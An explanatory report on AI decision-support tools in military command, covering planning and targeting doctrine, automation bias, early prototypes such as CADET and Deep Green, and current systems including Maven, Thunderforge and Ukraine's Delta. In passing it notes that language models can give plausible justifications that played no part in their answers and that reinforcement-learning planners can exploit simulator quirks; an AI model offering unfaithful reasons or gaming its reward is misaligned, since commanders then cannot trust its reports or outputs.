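# AI decision support in military command: how commanders use it, how far they rely on it, and what it does to casualties

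## What do senior commanders decide, and what is AI decision support?

AI decision support in military command is the use of artificial intelligence to help commanders and their staffs understand a situation, choose targets and make plans, while a person still makes the decision. The software combines reports from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted calls into one picture, ranks possible targets, drafts plans and estimates how each might turn out. Armed forces have used similar computer aids since the 1970s. Early systems followed decision rules that experts wrote by hand, while current ones learn patterns from large sets of data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces this shift in a survey of military systems. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform from the company Palantir.

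Commanders at the levels between the battlefield and the government are particularly interested in these tools. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) attributes this to how much information they must absorb quickly before making life-and-death decisions.

### Levels of war, commanders and staffs

Military writers divide war into three levels. At the strategic level, for example, the government of a country that has lost a coastal province to an invader must decide whether to retake it by force, how many lives and how much risk of a wider war that is worth, and what settlement it would accept. Strategic judgement means answering such questions and noticing when military success has stopped serving the purpose of the war.

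The theatre commander works at the operational level, which links battles to the aims of the war. For example, the commander might plan to cut the invader's supply route, then isolate the main port, then take it. The U.S. Army field manual *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) defines an operation as "a sequence of tactical actions with a common purpose". A division that seizes a river crossing as part of such an operation fights at the tactical level. In practice the levels overlap. A theatre commander advises the government as well as directing corps, and one badly chosen strike can change the politics of a war.

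A commander has the authority to decide and answers for the result. The staff gathers information, works out details, offers options and writes the orders. The U.S. Army's handbook for staffs, *Military Decision-Making Process*, describes planning as how they "operationalize the commander's vision". *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes just three or four officers working out the moves of a division, which has about 12,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 weapons.

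The Army's field manual separates the science of operations from the art. The science is what a staff can calculate, such as force ratios, weapon ranges and movement tables. The art is deciding and accepting risk where calculation is not enough, and the manual lists morale, shock and the sympathies of the population among the human factors that often settle the outcome. Software is obviously useful for the science, but its role in the art is much less clear, partly because more data does not reduce some kinds of uncertainty. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fair coin. Enough tosses will establish that it lands heads half the time, but nobody can use them to predict the next toss. An enemy commander's move tomorrow is to some extent unpredictable in the same way.

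### How a staff makes a plan

The US Army's planning method has seven steps. *Military Decision-making Process (MDMP)*, a commercial study guide from The Lightning Press, summarises them from Army doctrine. The Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) still treats the method as the main planning process for division staffs. For the division at the river, the steps would run roughly as follows.

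1. Receive the mission. The corps orders the division to seize a crossing within three days. The staff collects maps and reports and works out how much of that time it can spend on planning.
2. Analyse the mission. The staff establishes what the order really requires and what it knows about the enemy, the ground and its own forces.
3. Develop courses of action. A course of action is one complete candidate plan. A commander typically wants at least three that differ in a real way: force the bridge, cross upstream at night, or land troops behind the defenders.
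4. War-game them. Officers play each plan through against the enemy's likeliest response and the most dangerous one, and estimate losses, timing and fuel.
5. Compare the results.
6. Decide. The commander picks a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
7. Issue the orders.

War-gaming takes much of the labour. Kott and colleagues estimate that it takes a planning team two to eight hours. The team produces a large chart, the synchronisation matrix, with time periods across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and logistics down the side. The staff uses the chart to find out whether the plan can work and where units must act together, but doesn't expect the battle to follow it.

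The step at which software comes in matters a good deal. A program that helps with war-gaming tests an idea a human had, while one that writes the courses of action supplies the idea. A program that scores courses of action also includes someone's view of how to weigh time against casualties.

### How a target becomes a strike

The targeting cycle runs alongside planning and covers the steps from finding a possible target to assessing the result of a strike. The student guide of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting school presents it in phases. The commander first states the objectives. If one is to stop enemy armour from moving, the staff might find that the armour depends on fuel and pick out a pumping station, checking what the building is and what stands near it. Analysts match weapons to the target and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. The commander approves the target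 and assigns forces, a unit plans and flies the mission, and the staff assesses the damage before the next round begins. When a target appears too suddenly for this routine, crews and staffs use a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) that may last minutes.

In a separate paper on joint fires, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that guidance runs from the top down and target development from the bottom up. A senior commander is therefore badly placed to examine the raw evidence for each target. The commander receives an entry on a list, with a justification and an estimate of harm that other people, or their software, have prepared.

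### What counts as AI decision support

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to inform the person making a decision, or to rank or propose options for them. Probasco and colleagues sort the tasks that governments and companies have suggested for these systems into awareness (mapping forces, spotting anomalies), planning and execution (choosing targets, pairing them with weapons, generating courses of action) and prediction (giving early warning of war, estimating the odds that a plan succeeds). Many products span all three.

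In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how a capable system might work inside the targeting cycle. Analysts ask for targets in an area and get a ranked list, each entry with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. One analyst picks a target and requests strike options. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The system returns a new option that uses a bomb with a larger blast radius, along with a revised estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer have to weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

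Unlike decision support, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human input at the time. Probasco and colleagues make the same distinction, excluding missile guidance and the control of drone swarms from decision support because no person uses the output to make a decision. The distinction matters legally because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks plans.

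Ordinary command software stores and displays what people or instruments put into it. Examples are a digital map of unit positions, a chat program and a table of ammunition stocks. Decision support adds an inference, a ranking or a proposal that nobody typed in. The boundary can look unclear because a spreadsheet can also hold a ranked list. Wood and colleagues report that Israel has played down one of its targeting systems by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet, but that comparison leaves out whether a person or the software produced the ranking.

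A language model is an AI system trained on text that can summarise, answer questions and draft plans, so it is natural to compare it with a human adviser. Probasco and colleagues are wary of products that vendors present as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because users who think of software as a companion will use it for tasks that nobody has tested. Unlike a language model, a colonel can lose a career over bad advice, and a commander can probe the colonel's reasons. CSET warns that language models may fabricate justifications, so the reasons a model gives may sound plausible but have played no part in producing its answer. Human advisers also rationalise, but a commander usually knows their record.

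### A hard case: seconds per target

A decision-support tool might rank people as targets for an officer who has a few seconds to approve each one. The closest well-known system is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces have used. Most public knowledge of it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Wood and colleagues write that Lavender combines patterns of calls and messages, social-media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, then flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Israel says that a human operator must approve any lethal action.

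By the definition above, a tool of this sort is decision support, since nothing happens until the officer agrees. In a few seconds, an officer can see that an entry has a name, a location and a score, but cannot go through the phone records behind the score. The officer therefore has almost no chance of discovering that the score is wrong. If officers approve nearly every entry, the people who chose the score's inputs and set the cut-off are in effect making the decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the same criticism of decision support in general, that the software shapes the set of choices before the human considers them.

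An autonomous weapon can involve more human judgement than a system that recommends targets. An officer who spends an hour setting the area, time window and class of ship before launching a self-guiding anti-ship missile has thought harder about that attack than an officer who approves several recommended names a minute. Wood and colleagues also think autonomous weapons are less likely than target recommenders to let people offload the decision to kill.

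The ranking tool still counts as decision support, because a person can reject its recommendations and remains accountable for approving them. But the label gives little indication of how much that person decides. Judging that requires knowing how long reviews last, whether reviewers can open the underlying evidence, and how often they reject a recommendation.

### Following advice and rejecting it

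The effect of a recommendation depends on whether it is good and how the officer responds to it. There are four possibilities: the officer follows good advice, ignores good advice and gets no benefit from it, follows bad advice, or catches the error in bad advice and avoids the harm.

| | The officer follows it | The officer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Well-placed reliance | Algorithm aversion |
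| **The advice is wrong** | Automation bias, if available evidence showed the error | Successful correction |

Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the officer acts on a bad recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a "depot" that a recent photograph on file shows to be a clinic. In an error of omission, the officer fails to act because the software raised no alarm, for example by ignoring a sentry's report of tanks that do not appear on the screen. When no available evidence contradicts the wrong advice, the problem is the data rather than automation bias, and training officers to be sceptical will not fix it.

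Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is right or better than the alternative. Even a tool that misidentifies one vehicle in five is worth following if the analysts who would replace it misidentify one in three.

Calibrated reliance lies between these. It means following machine advice as often as its real accuracy in the situation warrants, which is different from following a tool that is 90 per cent accurate 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the tool makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and the officer cannot tell which. Accepting them all gives 90 correct calls. Rejecting ten at random discards, on average, nine good ones and one bad one, which leaves 82 correct calls. Rejecting a recommendation makes sense when the officer has information that the tool lacks, or when wrongly accepting does much more harm than wrongly rejecting, as is often the case in targeting. At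 90 per cent accuracy, accepting every recommendation is worthwhile only if the harm of one wrong strike is less than nine times the gain from one right strike.

A system's accuracy also varies from place to place. Probasco and colleagues note that a model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston would not necessarily work on images of Germany or Russia. Commanders who sensibly relied on a system in one theatre may therefore be reckless to rely on it as much in another.

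Dependence, by contrast, means being unable to do a task adequately without the tool, whether or not one trusts its advice. A staff that distrusts its planning software and checks every line may still have forgotten how to war-game on paper, while a staff that accepts nearly everything may keep its old skills through regular practice. Writers often don't distinguish dependence from trust. For example, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* warns against "blind dependence" on a system's outputs, which this report calls automation bias.

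### Two earlier attempts: CADET and Deep Green

The American military tried to automate parts of staff work well before language models existed. Between 1996 and 2002, a Pittsburgh company developed a prototype to automate the war-gaming step, called CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool), with money from the Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to Kott and colleagues, who built it, a planner entered the commander's sketch as some 2 to 20 broad tasks. The program used stored military knowledge to break these into smaller tasks, assigned units and times, plotted routes, estimated losses and supplies, and added likely enemy reactions and friendly counter-moves. It took about 20 seconds on a laptop to produce a plan of up to 500 actions. The developers considered game-theoretic methods, which search for a strategy by themselves, but rejected them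 partly because the plan had to stay within the commander's concept.

In a test of CADET, nine judges, mostly serving Army and Marine officers, graded plans for five brigade attacks without knowing how the plans had been made. To check for bias for or against computers, the experimenters disguised some human plans as machine products and gave some CADET plans spelling mistakes. They found no bias against plans that looked computerised. On a ten-point scale, CADET averaged 4.2 and the human staffs 4.4. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that CADET won two of the five scenarios, lost two and drew one. A CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, including light editing by a retired officer, compared with an estimated 16 for a staff.

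The time saving is so large that errors in the estimate hardly matter. The evidence for equal quality is weaker. Each judge graded four plans, giving 36 grades in total with a standard deviation of about 2. By a rough calculation, a test of that size could easily miss a true difference of a whole point. The judges also graded the plans as documents, and a plan that reads well may still fail against an enemy. RAID, a later DARPA programme on predicting enemy moves, used ideas from CADET.

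Deep Green, which DARPA launched in the late 2000s, was meant to help commanders during the battle as well as in planning. Its manager, Colonel John Surdu, had seen events overturn plans before units could carry them out. In *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association, Surdu describes three main parts. Commander's Associate would turn a hand-drawn sketch and spoken remarks into a plan. Blitzkrieg would generate many ways both sides' options might play out. Crystal Ball would compare those futures with reports from the actual battle and alert the commander when a bad one became more likely. The target was to produce and analyse three options for each side in under 30 minutes at first, and in three minutes by the end of the program.

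Humans were to supply the courses of action. In its solicitation, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, DARPA acknowledged that leaders in the field generally did not want a machine to generate them. It still planned some modest work on machine-generated courses of action, starting with variations on the human ones.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) requested $4.2 million for the 2012 fiscal year to build Deep Green into the Army's existing command systems and test it in exercises against a live, thinking opponent. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) listed the programme as complete, with no money for 2012, and reported that its technologies had "transitioned to the Army". Its list of achievements includes virtual field exercises but not the trial against a live opponent, and the entry names no unit that went on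 to use the software.

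## Which AI tools do commanders and their staffs use now?

The Maven Smart System has gone much further than Deep Green did. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, and American commanders had used it in a war. Most other tools have reached only an exercise, a contract or an announcement, though vendors' descriptions often make it hard to tell them from tools in actual use.

### From drone video to a command platform

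During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, set up Project Maven, a small team under a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, to bring AI into military operations. Its first software searched drone footage using computer vision, which recognises objects in images. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS that draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

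Cukor also wanted to connect the analysts who find targets with the units that strike them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how he found a partner in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers practised finding, approving and striking targets, first in simulation and finally with live rounds. Engineers from at least 21 companies revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. The corps commander judged their progress by how efficiently soldiers could process targets, rather than by development milestones. The Maven Smart System grew out of this work. "Maven" is also still the name of the wider programme, which includes the computer-vision models whose detections the system displays.

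In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. Feinberg also put Maven under the Pentagon's chief AI office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that this office is now called the Super Intelligence Office.

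### What an officer sees and does in Maven

A user works from a map that combines drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents with the positions of friendly forces. The version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a strike runs roughly like this:

1. Computer-vision models find a possible target, such as a missile launcher, in a live video or satellite feed. The program draws a yellow box around it.
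2. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
3. A user selects the launcher and asks for ways to strike it. An algorithm proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The software carries the request up the chain of command.
5. After an officer orders the strike, staff watch its effects through the same screen and store the damage assessment there.

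An analyst can check the yellow box against the picture, but judging the ranking requires knowing how the algorithm weighs speed against the other criteria. CSIS lists the criteria but not their weights.

Newer tools use language models, which let users question the data in ordinary English, analyse documents they upload and build assistants for particular jobs. One tool helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, a notoriously slow process. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. If so, the software now helps with work that humans mainly did in CADET and Deep Green, but there is little public evidence of this. Palantir's best-known demonstration, from 2023, showed an invented scenario with functions that the company was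 still planning. An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS cites no test behind either number.

Maven replaced several separate systems. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said there had been "eight or nine", with people moving detections between them by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September he was saying "six, eight, ten", so the number is evidently approximate. Analysts had sometimes worked from printouts collected at different terminals. Cukor estimates that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If he is roughly right, much of Maven's speed comes from putting the data in one place, which a shared database without AI could also have done.

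Maven is also replacing written reports. Since July 2026, all Marine units have had to report their operations through a Maven application called ODIN. Marines now enter structured data instead of narrative text, and AI tools combine the entries into a dashboard for commanders (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). This should save time and make reports easier to compare, but it may also lose information that doesn't fit a form, such as a lieutenant's impression that townspeople have become afraid of their own police.

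### Who has access to it

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Growth was no faster during the Iran war than before it, although Mazol linked the increase to the war. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir has said that the number doubles every six months. At that rate, Maven would have had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and about 127,000 by September.

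The number of users is also a poor measure of use in command. The Marine Corps bought a licence that took effect on 1 October 2026 and opens Maven to every command in the service, including the reserves. Previously only selected commands had access, and only through a secret-level network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before a training summit in August. That is around 3 per cent of the active-duty force. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes staff elsewhere using Maven for supply chains, unit readiness and budgets, so the Pentagon's total includes many people who do no targeting work.

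The Army has told its Command and General Staff College to add Maven to the core course for mid-career officers. These officers will run planning staffs over the next decade, so the decision may matter more in the long run than the number of accounts.

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, and it reached initial operating capability, the first stage of real service, in 2026. All 32 member states and everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, have access. Arnel David, the American colonel in charge of the rollout, told Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that generals and admirals support the change, but that his own peers resist it and would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". Colonels direct much of a headquarters' daily work, so NATO staffs probably use Maven less than their access to it would suggest.

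### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's effect on a headquarters comes from Probasco, who reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using the platform, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell was reputedly the most efficient in American military history. The corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell, compared with more than 2,000 staff for the 2003 cell.

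This measures how many people a headquarters needs to move targets through the cycle at a given standard. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. Probasco deliberately left out operational details, and she does not define "performance" or say how many targets either cell handled.

The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of people. The corps's cell had 20 soldiers, whereas the 2,000 seem to include staff who supported the 2003 cell from outside. Maven has outside support too, including the engineers who worked beside the soldiers and the people who labelled millions of images to train its models. The settings also differed, since the corps fired at practice targets in an exercise, while the 2003 cell worked against an enemy who hid and moved among civilians.

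Most importantly, the comparison doesn't include an error rate. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for analysts with the corps. The models have improved since, but a small cell that works faster can also make more mistakes in the same amount of time. Soldiers in the exercises noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off for that reason.

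The saving would be very large even if the true ratio were ten to one rather than a hundred to one. Army leaders want to use it to work faster, and hope to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions and each worked alone, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

### The tempo of the Iran war

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. It used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven existed. Experts cited by RTÉ put the scale at roughly twice that of the 2003 "Shock and Awe" assault on Iraq.

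Both can be right if they count different things. The tenfold figure appears to compare how many targets a staff can process in a day, which was reportedly fewer than 100 before Maven. But before a planned war, staffs can spend months preparing the target list. Nobody has said publicly how many of the 1,000 targets were already on file, so the first day is a poor test of how quickly Maven helps people find new ones.

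The later figures are more informative. Officials credit Maven with helping to hit more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days. By subtraction, American forces struck about 330 targets a day on days two to four and kept up about the same pace for the next five weeks. To do that, staffs had to keep supplying targets long after the opening strikes. Maven plausibly helped, since it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. But the pace also depended on the number of aircraft and missiles and on the state of Iran's defences, and there is no comparable campaign without Maven to show how much it added. The first day's targets included a girls' school in Minab, which a later section discusses.

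Senior officers have confirmed that they used AI but have said little about how. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign as head of Central Command, said in a briefing on 11 March that AI tools "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. Cooper had reason to make his headquarters sound formidable in public during a war, but his statement does show that AI was used at the operational level.

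At the start of the war, Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude, which the Pentagon has since moved to replace after a contract dispute. Klare writes that the combined system could list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Three people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post, in a report that OODA Loop reproduces in part, that it helped with real-time targeting and setting priorities. The Decoder, citing the Post, reports that Claude helped generate around 1,000 prioritised targets on the first day.

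"Helping to generate" could mean anything from proposing a building nobody had considered to sorting a list compiled by analysts. The first gives a model much more influence, and it is unclear from public accounts how often Claude did either. Ranking targets by strategic importance also requires a view of what the war is meant to achieve. According to Terrill, officials have said that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations, which is about 70 pages a second. Officers can read only a tiny part of this, so they depend on the software's selection even when no model suggests a target.

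The war also exposed weaknesses outside targeting. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply data, and asked whether its logistics could support such a campaign for months or years. For a theatre commander, knowing whether the missiles will last 90 days can matter more than finding the next target. At Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies around the world, technical experts built dozens of prototype apps alongside operators during the war (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

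### Thunderforge and the planning staffs

Maven has been used mostly for targeting. The main American project for campaign planning is Thunderforge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that Scale AI won the prototype contract, with software from Anduril and language models from Microsoft. The first customers were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the theatre headquarters that would run a war with China or Russia.

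Thunderforge uses AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps and can operate other software. The agents were meant to criticise a draft war plan, each from the standpoint of a different military domain such as air, sea or cyber, and point out weaknesses that human planners had missed. They would also query internal databases and run the Pentagon's own simulations. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which reposts an IEEE Spectrum article, describes the project as experimental and at an early stage in 2025. In this form, Thunderforge is closer to CADET's war-gaming than to a tool that writes plans.

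Indo-Pacific Command tried some of the tools in June 2025 in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025) that this was the first time the headquarters had used online AI tools to help.

By autumn 2026 Scale AI was advertising a 36 per cent cut in strategic and operational planning time, in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, reports a narrower result, that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. An unnamed defence research organisation ran the test. Mission analysis is the second of seven steps in the Army's planning method. If it takes a third of the total time, cutting it by 36 per cent would shorten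 planning as a whole by 12 per cent.

Control groups make this a better kind of evidence than the 18th Airborne Corps comparison, but the summary doesn't include the number of teams or how their work was graded. It is also plausible that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks, as claimed, because the traditional method needs specialist programmers. All of this concerns exercises and tests, and neither the company's advertisement nor the summary identifies a real operation that a staff planned with Thunderforge.

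Other American projects are at a similar stage or an earlier one. Tucker (2026) covers one such tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, though the title states a goal, not a demonstrated result. Army leaders praised AI-enabled command at a conference in Honolulu in May 2026, shortly after the Army's I Corps had finished a large exercise. Lacdan (2026), in *LANPAC 2026*, notes that the units in that exercise had to coordinate attacks while limiting their digital footprint. These two goals are in tension because a headquarters that constantly sends and receives data is easier for an enemy to find.

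### Chatbots in headquarters

Officers also use general-purpose chatbots. Since December 2025, the Pentagon has offered commercial language models to its roughly three million staff through a site called GenAI.mil.

The clearest account from a senior officer came two months earlier. Major General William "Hank" Taylor, then acting commander of the Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters at an Army conference that "Chat and I are really close lately". DefenseScoop reports that he was using AI to shape how he leads, and that his forces were using it in both low- and high-stakes operations. According to Militarnyi's *Some U.S. Military Personnel, Including Generals, Begin Using Generative Chatbots for Decision-Making*, Taylor said he was trying to build models that analyse how he makes military and personal decisions that affect him and thousands of soldiers. He also mentioned predicting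 supply shortages.

Taylor's remarks drew criticism within the profession. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that people generally automate the tasks they would rather not do, so a commander who hands personnel matters to a chatbot makes subordinates feel unimportant. This objection would hold even if the chatbot's advice were excellent. But Taylor described something closer to asking the chatbot for a second opinion than to letting it decide. His account does not identify any military decision that the advice changed.

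Indo-Pacific Command, a theatre headquarters, had gone beyond individual experiments and concentrated on one company's models, Anthropic's. It had to adjust when the government banned them (Defense One, *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust*, 2026).

### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's main system, Delta, grew from the work of volunteers, and the government formally adopted it in 2023. It places reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people on a shared live map, which soldiers can open on a laptop, tablet or phone. In August 2025 the defence ministry announced that it had extended Delta to all levels of the armed forces.

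Much of Delta is ordinary command software. Its AI is mainly in the Avengers module, which recognises vehicles in drone video. The ministry has said that Avengers makes about 12,000 detections a week. Like Maven's totals, this figure measures volume and is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. But Delta has been used daily for years in a major war against an enemy that jams signals and builds decoys, conditions that few Western systems have faced for so long.

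Israel's Gospel and Lavender have also seen heavy use in combat, and a later section takes them up with the question of casualties.

### Chinese and Russian programmes

China's military follows Maven closely. 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an October 2026 article from the People's Liberation Army's newspaper, describes the platform as permanent infrastructure for American joint command. Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin, who wrote it, say that jamming, camouflage and city buildings make Maven's recognition less accurate, that storing secret data in one place creates a security risk, and that the volume of output can overload a commander. They don't name the tests they refer to and rely on foreign press reports for Maven's combat record, so the article is better evidence of Chinese thinking than of how Maven performs.

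Public evidence about China's tools consists largely of research papers. In 2024 researchers with ties to the army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a chatbot built on Meta's openly available Llama model to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Another group, at the military's Joint Operations College, described an "AI commander" that leads forces in simulated war games. These papers are evidence of interest and technical skill, but they do not show that any Chinese theatre commander uses either system. Because China's military is secretive, an equivalent of Maven might be in use there and leave few public traces.

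Since 2014, Russia's National Defence Management Centre in Moscow has gathered information from across the armed forces for the leadership. In 2025 Russian officials described a newer system, Svod, which is meant to combine satellite, drone and other reconnaissance for battlefield commanders and add AI-assisted assessments. There is little evidence of how well it works or how many units have it.

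### The tools compared

The last column of the table rates the evidence that people use each tool, which is separate from whether its advice is any good.

| Tool | User | Level of command | Function | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | US forces | Tactical to strategic; best documented at corps and theatre | Shared picture, target detection, ranking of weapons, damage assessment | Strong for wartime use; weak for accuracy and for its separate effect on tempo |
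| Language models in Maven | US forces | Mainly theatre | Questions in plain English, target lists and priorities, draft courses of action | Moderate for use in the Iran war; weak for what the models contributed |
| Maven (NATO version) | Allied Command Operations | Operational and strategic | Shared picture and data exchange between allies | Moderate: in service since 2026, with little published on daily use |
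| Thunderforge | Indo-Pacific and European Commands | Operational | Criticism of plans, simulation, mission analysis | Moderate for exercises; none public for real operations |
| Transportation Command apps | US Transportation Command | Operational and strategic | Transport and logistics | Weak: prototypes built during the Iran war |
| General-purpose chatbots | Individual officers and staffs | All | Drafting, supply forecasts, personal advice on decisions | Strong for use; anecdotal for effect on decisions |
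| Delta, with Avengers | Ukraine's armed forces | Mainly tactical, with access at all levels | Live map, recognition of vehicles in video | Strong for wartime use; official figures only for detections |
| ChatBIT and the "AI commander" | Chinese military researchers | Operational, by design | Intelligence advice, command in simulations | Weak: research papers |
| Svod | Russian forces | Tactical | Combined reconnaissance picture, AI-assisted assessments | Weak: official statements |

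## How does an AI tool produce a plan, and how good are the plans?

For a small, well-defined problem, such as which aircraft should strike a given target, software can draft a list of options in seconds, while a trained crew takes about a quarter of an hour. US Air Force experiments in 2025 showed this fairly clearly, but the share of workable options ranged from 70 per cent for one tool to 97 per cent for the best tool on a different task. Plans for a division or a theatre are harder to produce and test because the software must first establish the enemy's position and intentions, and a mistake there affects every later step.

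### From sensor data to a picture of the enemy

Few developers publish how their planning software works. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) gives the fullest public description of the whole process. Two of the three researchers work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. Their design follows published doctrine. They report no tests of it, but existing tools perform many of the same steps.

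To plan for the division in the first section, which has three days to seize a river crossing, the software starts with the corps's written order and a stream of reports. In the Korean design, a language model extracts the tasks, purpose and constraints from the order, while other models process video, speech and sensor readings. The software then has to combine the results. A drone might film six vehicles in a wood at 06:10, and an intercepted call might place a company headquarters there at 06:25. These could be one unit or two, and miscounting them would double or halve the enemy force on the map. Much of the work at this stage is dull, such as reconciling incompatible data formats. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, counted these formats among his toughest problems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with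 Limitations of AI*.

To find the vehicles, a computer-vision model looks for patterns it learned from labelled images. It draws a box around anything that resembles a known type of object and attaches a score, such as 0.8 for "tank". Engineers set the minimum score for a box to appear. Lowering it reveals more real tanks but also produces more false alarms. Armed forces accept these errors because they have so many images to review. CSIS cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day of its 2022 imagery. Even so, SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) describes American intelligence and defence organisations as still relying mainly on people to examine imagery.

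The next step is to estimate where the unseen enemy units are. Park and colleagues would train a model on the enemy's doctrine, which might place command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind hills. The model fits this template to the real terrain and adjusts it to match the units that drones have found. On the map, solid lines mark observed units and dashed lines mark estimated ones. The software then generates several possible enemy plans and ranks them by likelihood and threat. This method assumes that the enemy roughly follows its own doctrine, which a good commander has reasons not to do.

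### Four ways to generate a plan

A rule-based planner applies knowledge that experts have written down. CADET, the war-gaming prototype from around 2000, largely worked this way. Given the task "seize the bridge", such a planner looks up what that involves and assigns units and times. An officer can trace each line of the plan back to a rule, but the program can do little when no rule fits the situation.

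Another approach is to simulate many combinations of moves by both sides and keep those that end well. Deep Green was meant to do something similar with options that humans had drawn. The number of possible sequences grows very quickly. If each side has five choices at each of six turns, there are about 244 million. The program therefore has to discard most of them early, and the rest are only as realistic as the simulator.

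Reinforcement learning replaces written rules with trial and error. A program fights simulated battles, receives a reward for results such as capturing ground, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which first learned from human games, used this method to reach grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. The method can find tactics that no expert would write down, but it can also exploit quirks of the simulator. Officers may also be unable to tell why the program prefers a move, which Park and colleagues consider a serious problem for commanders who have to justify their decisions.

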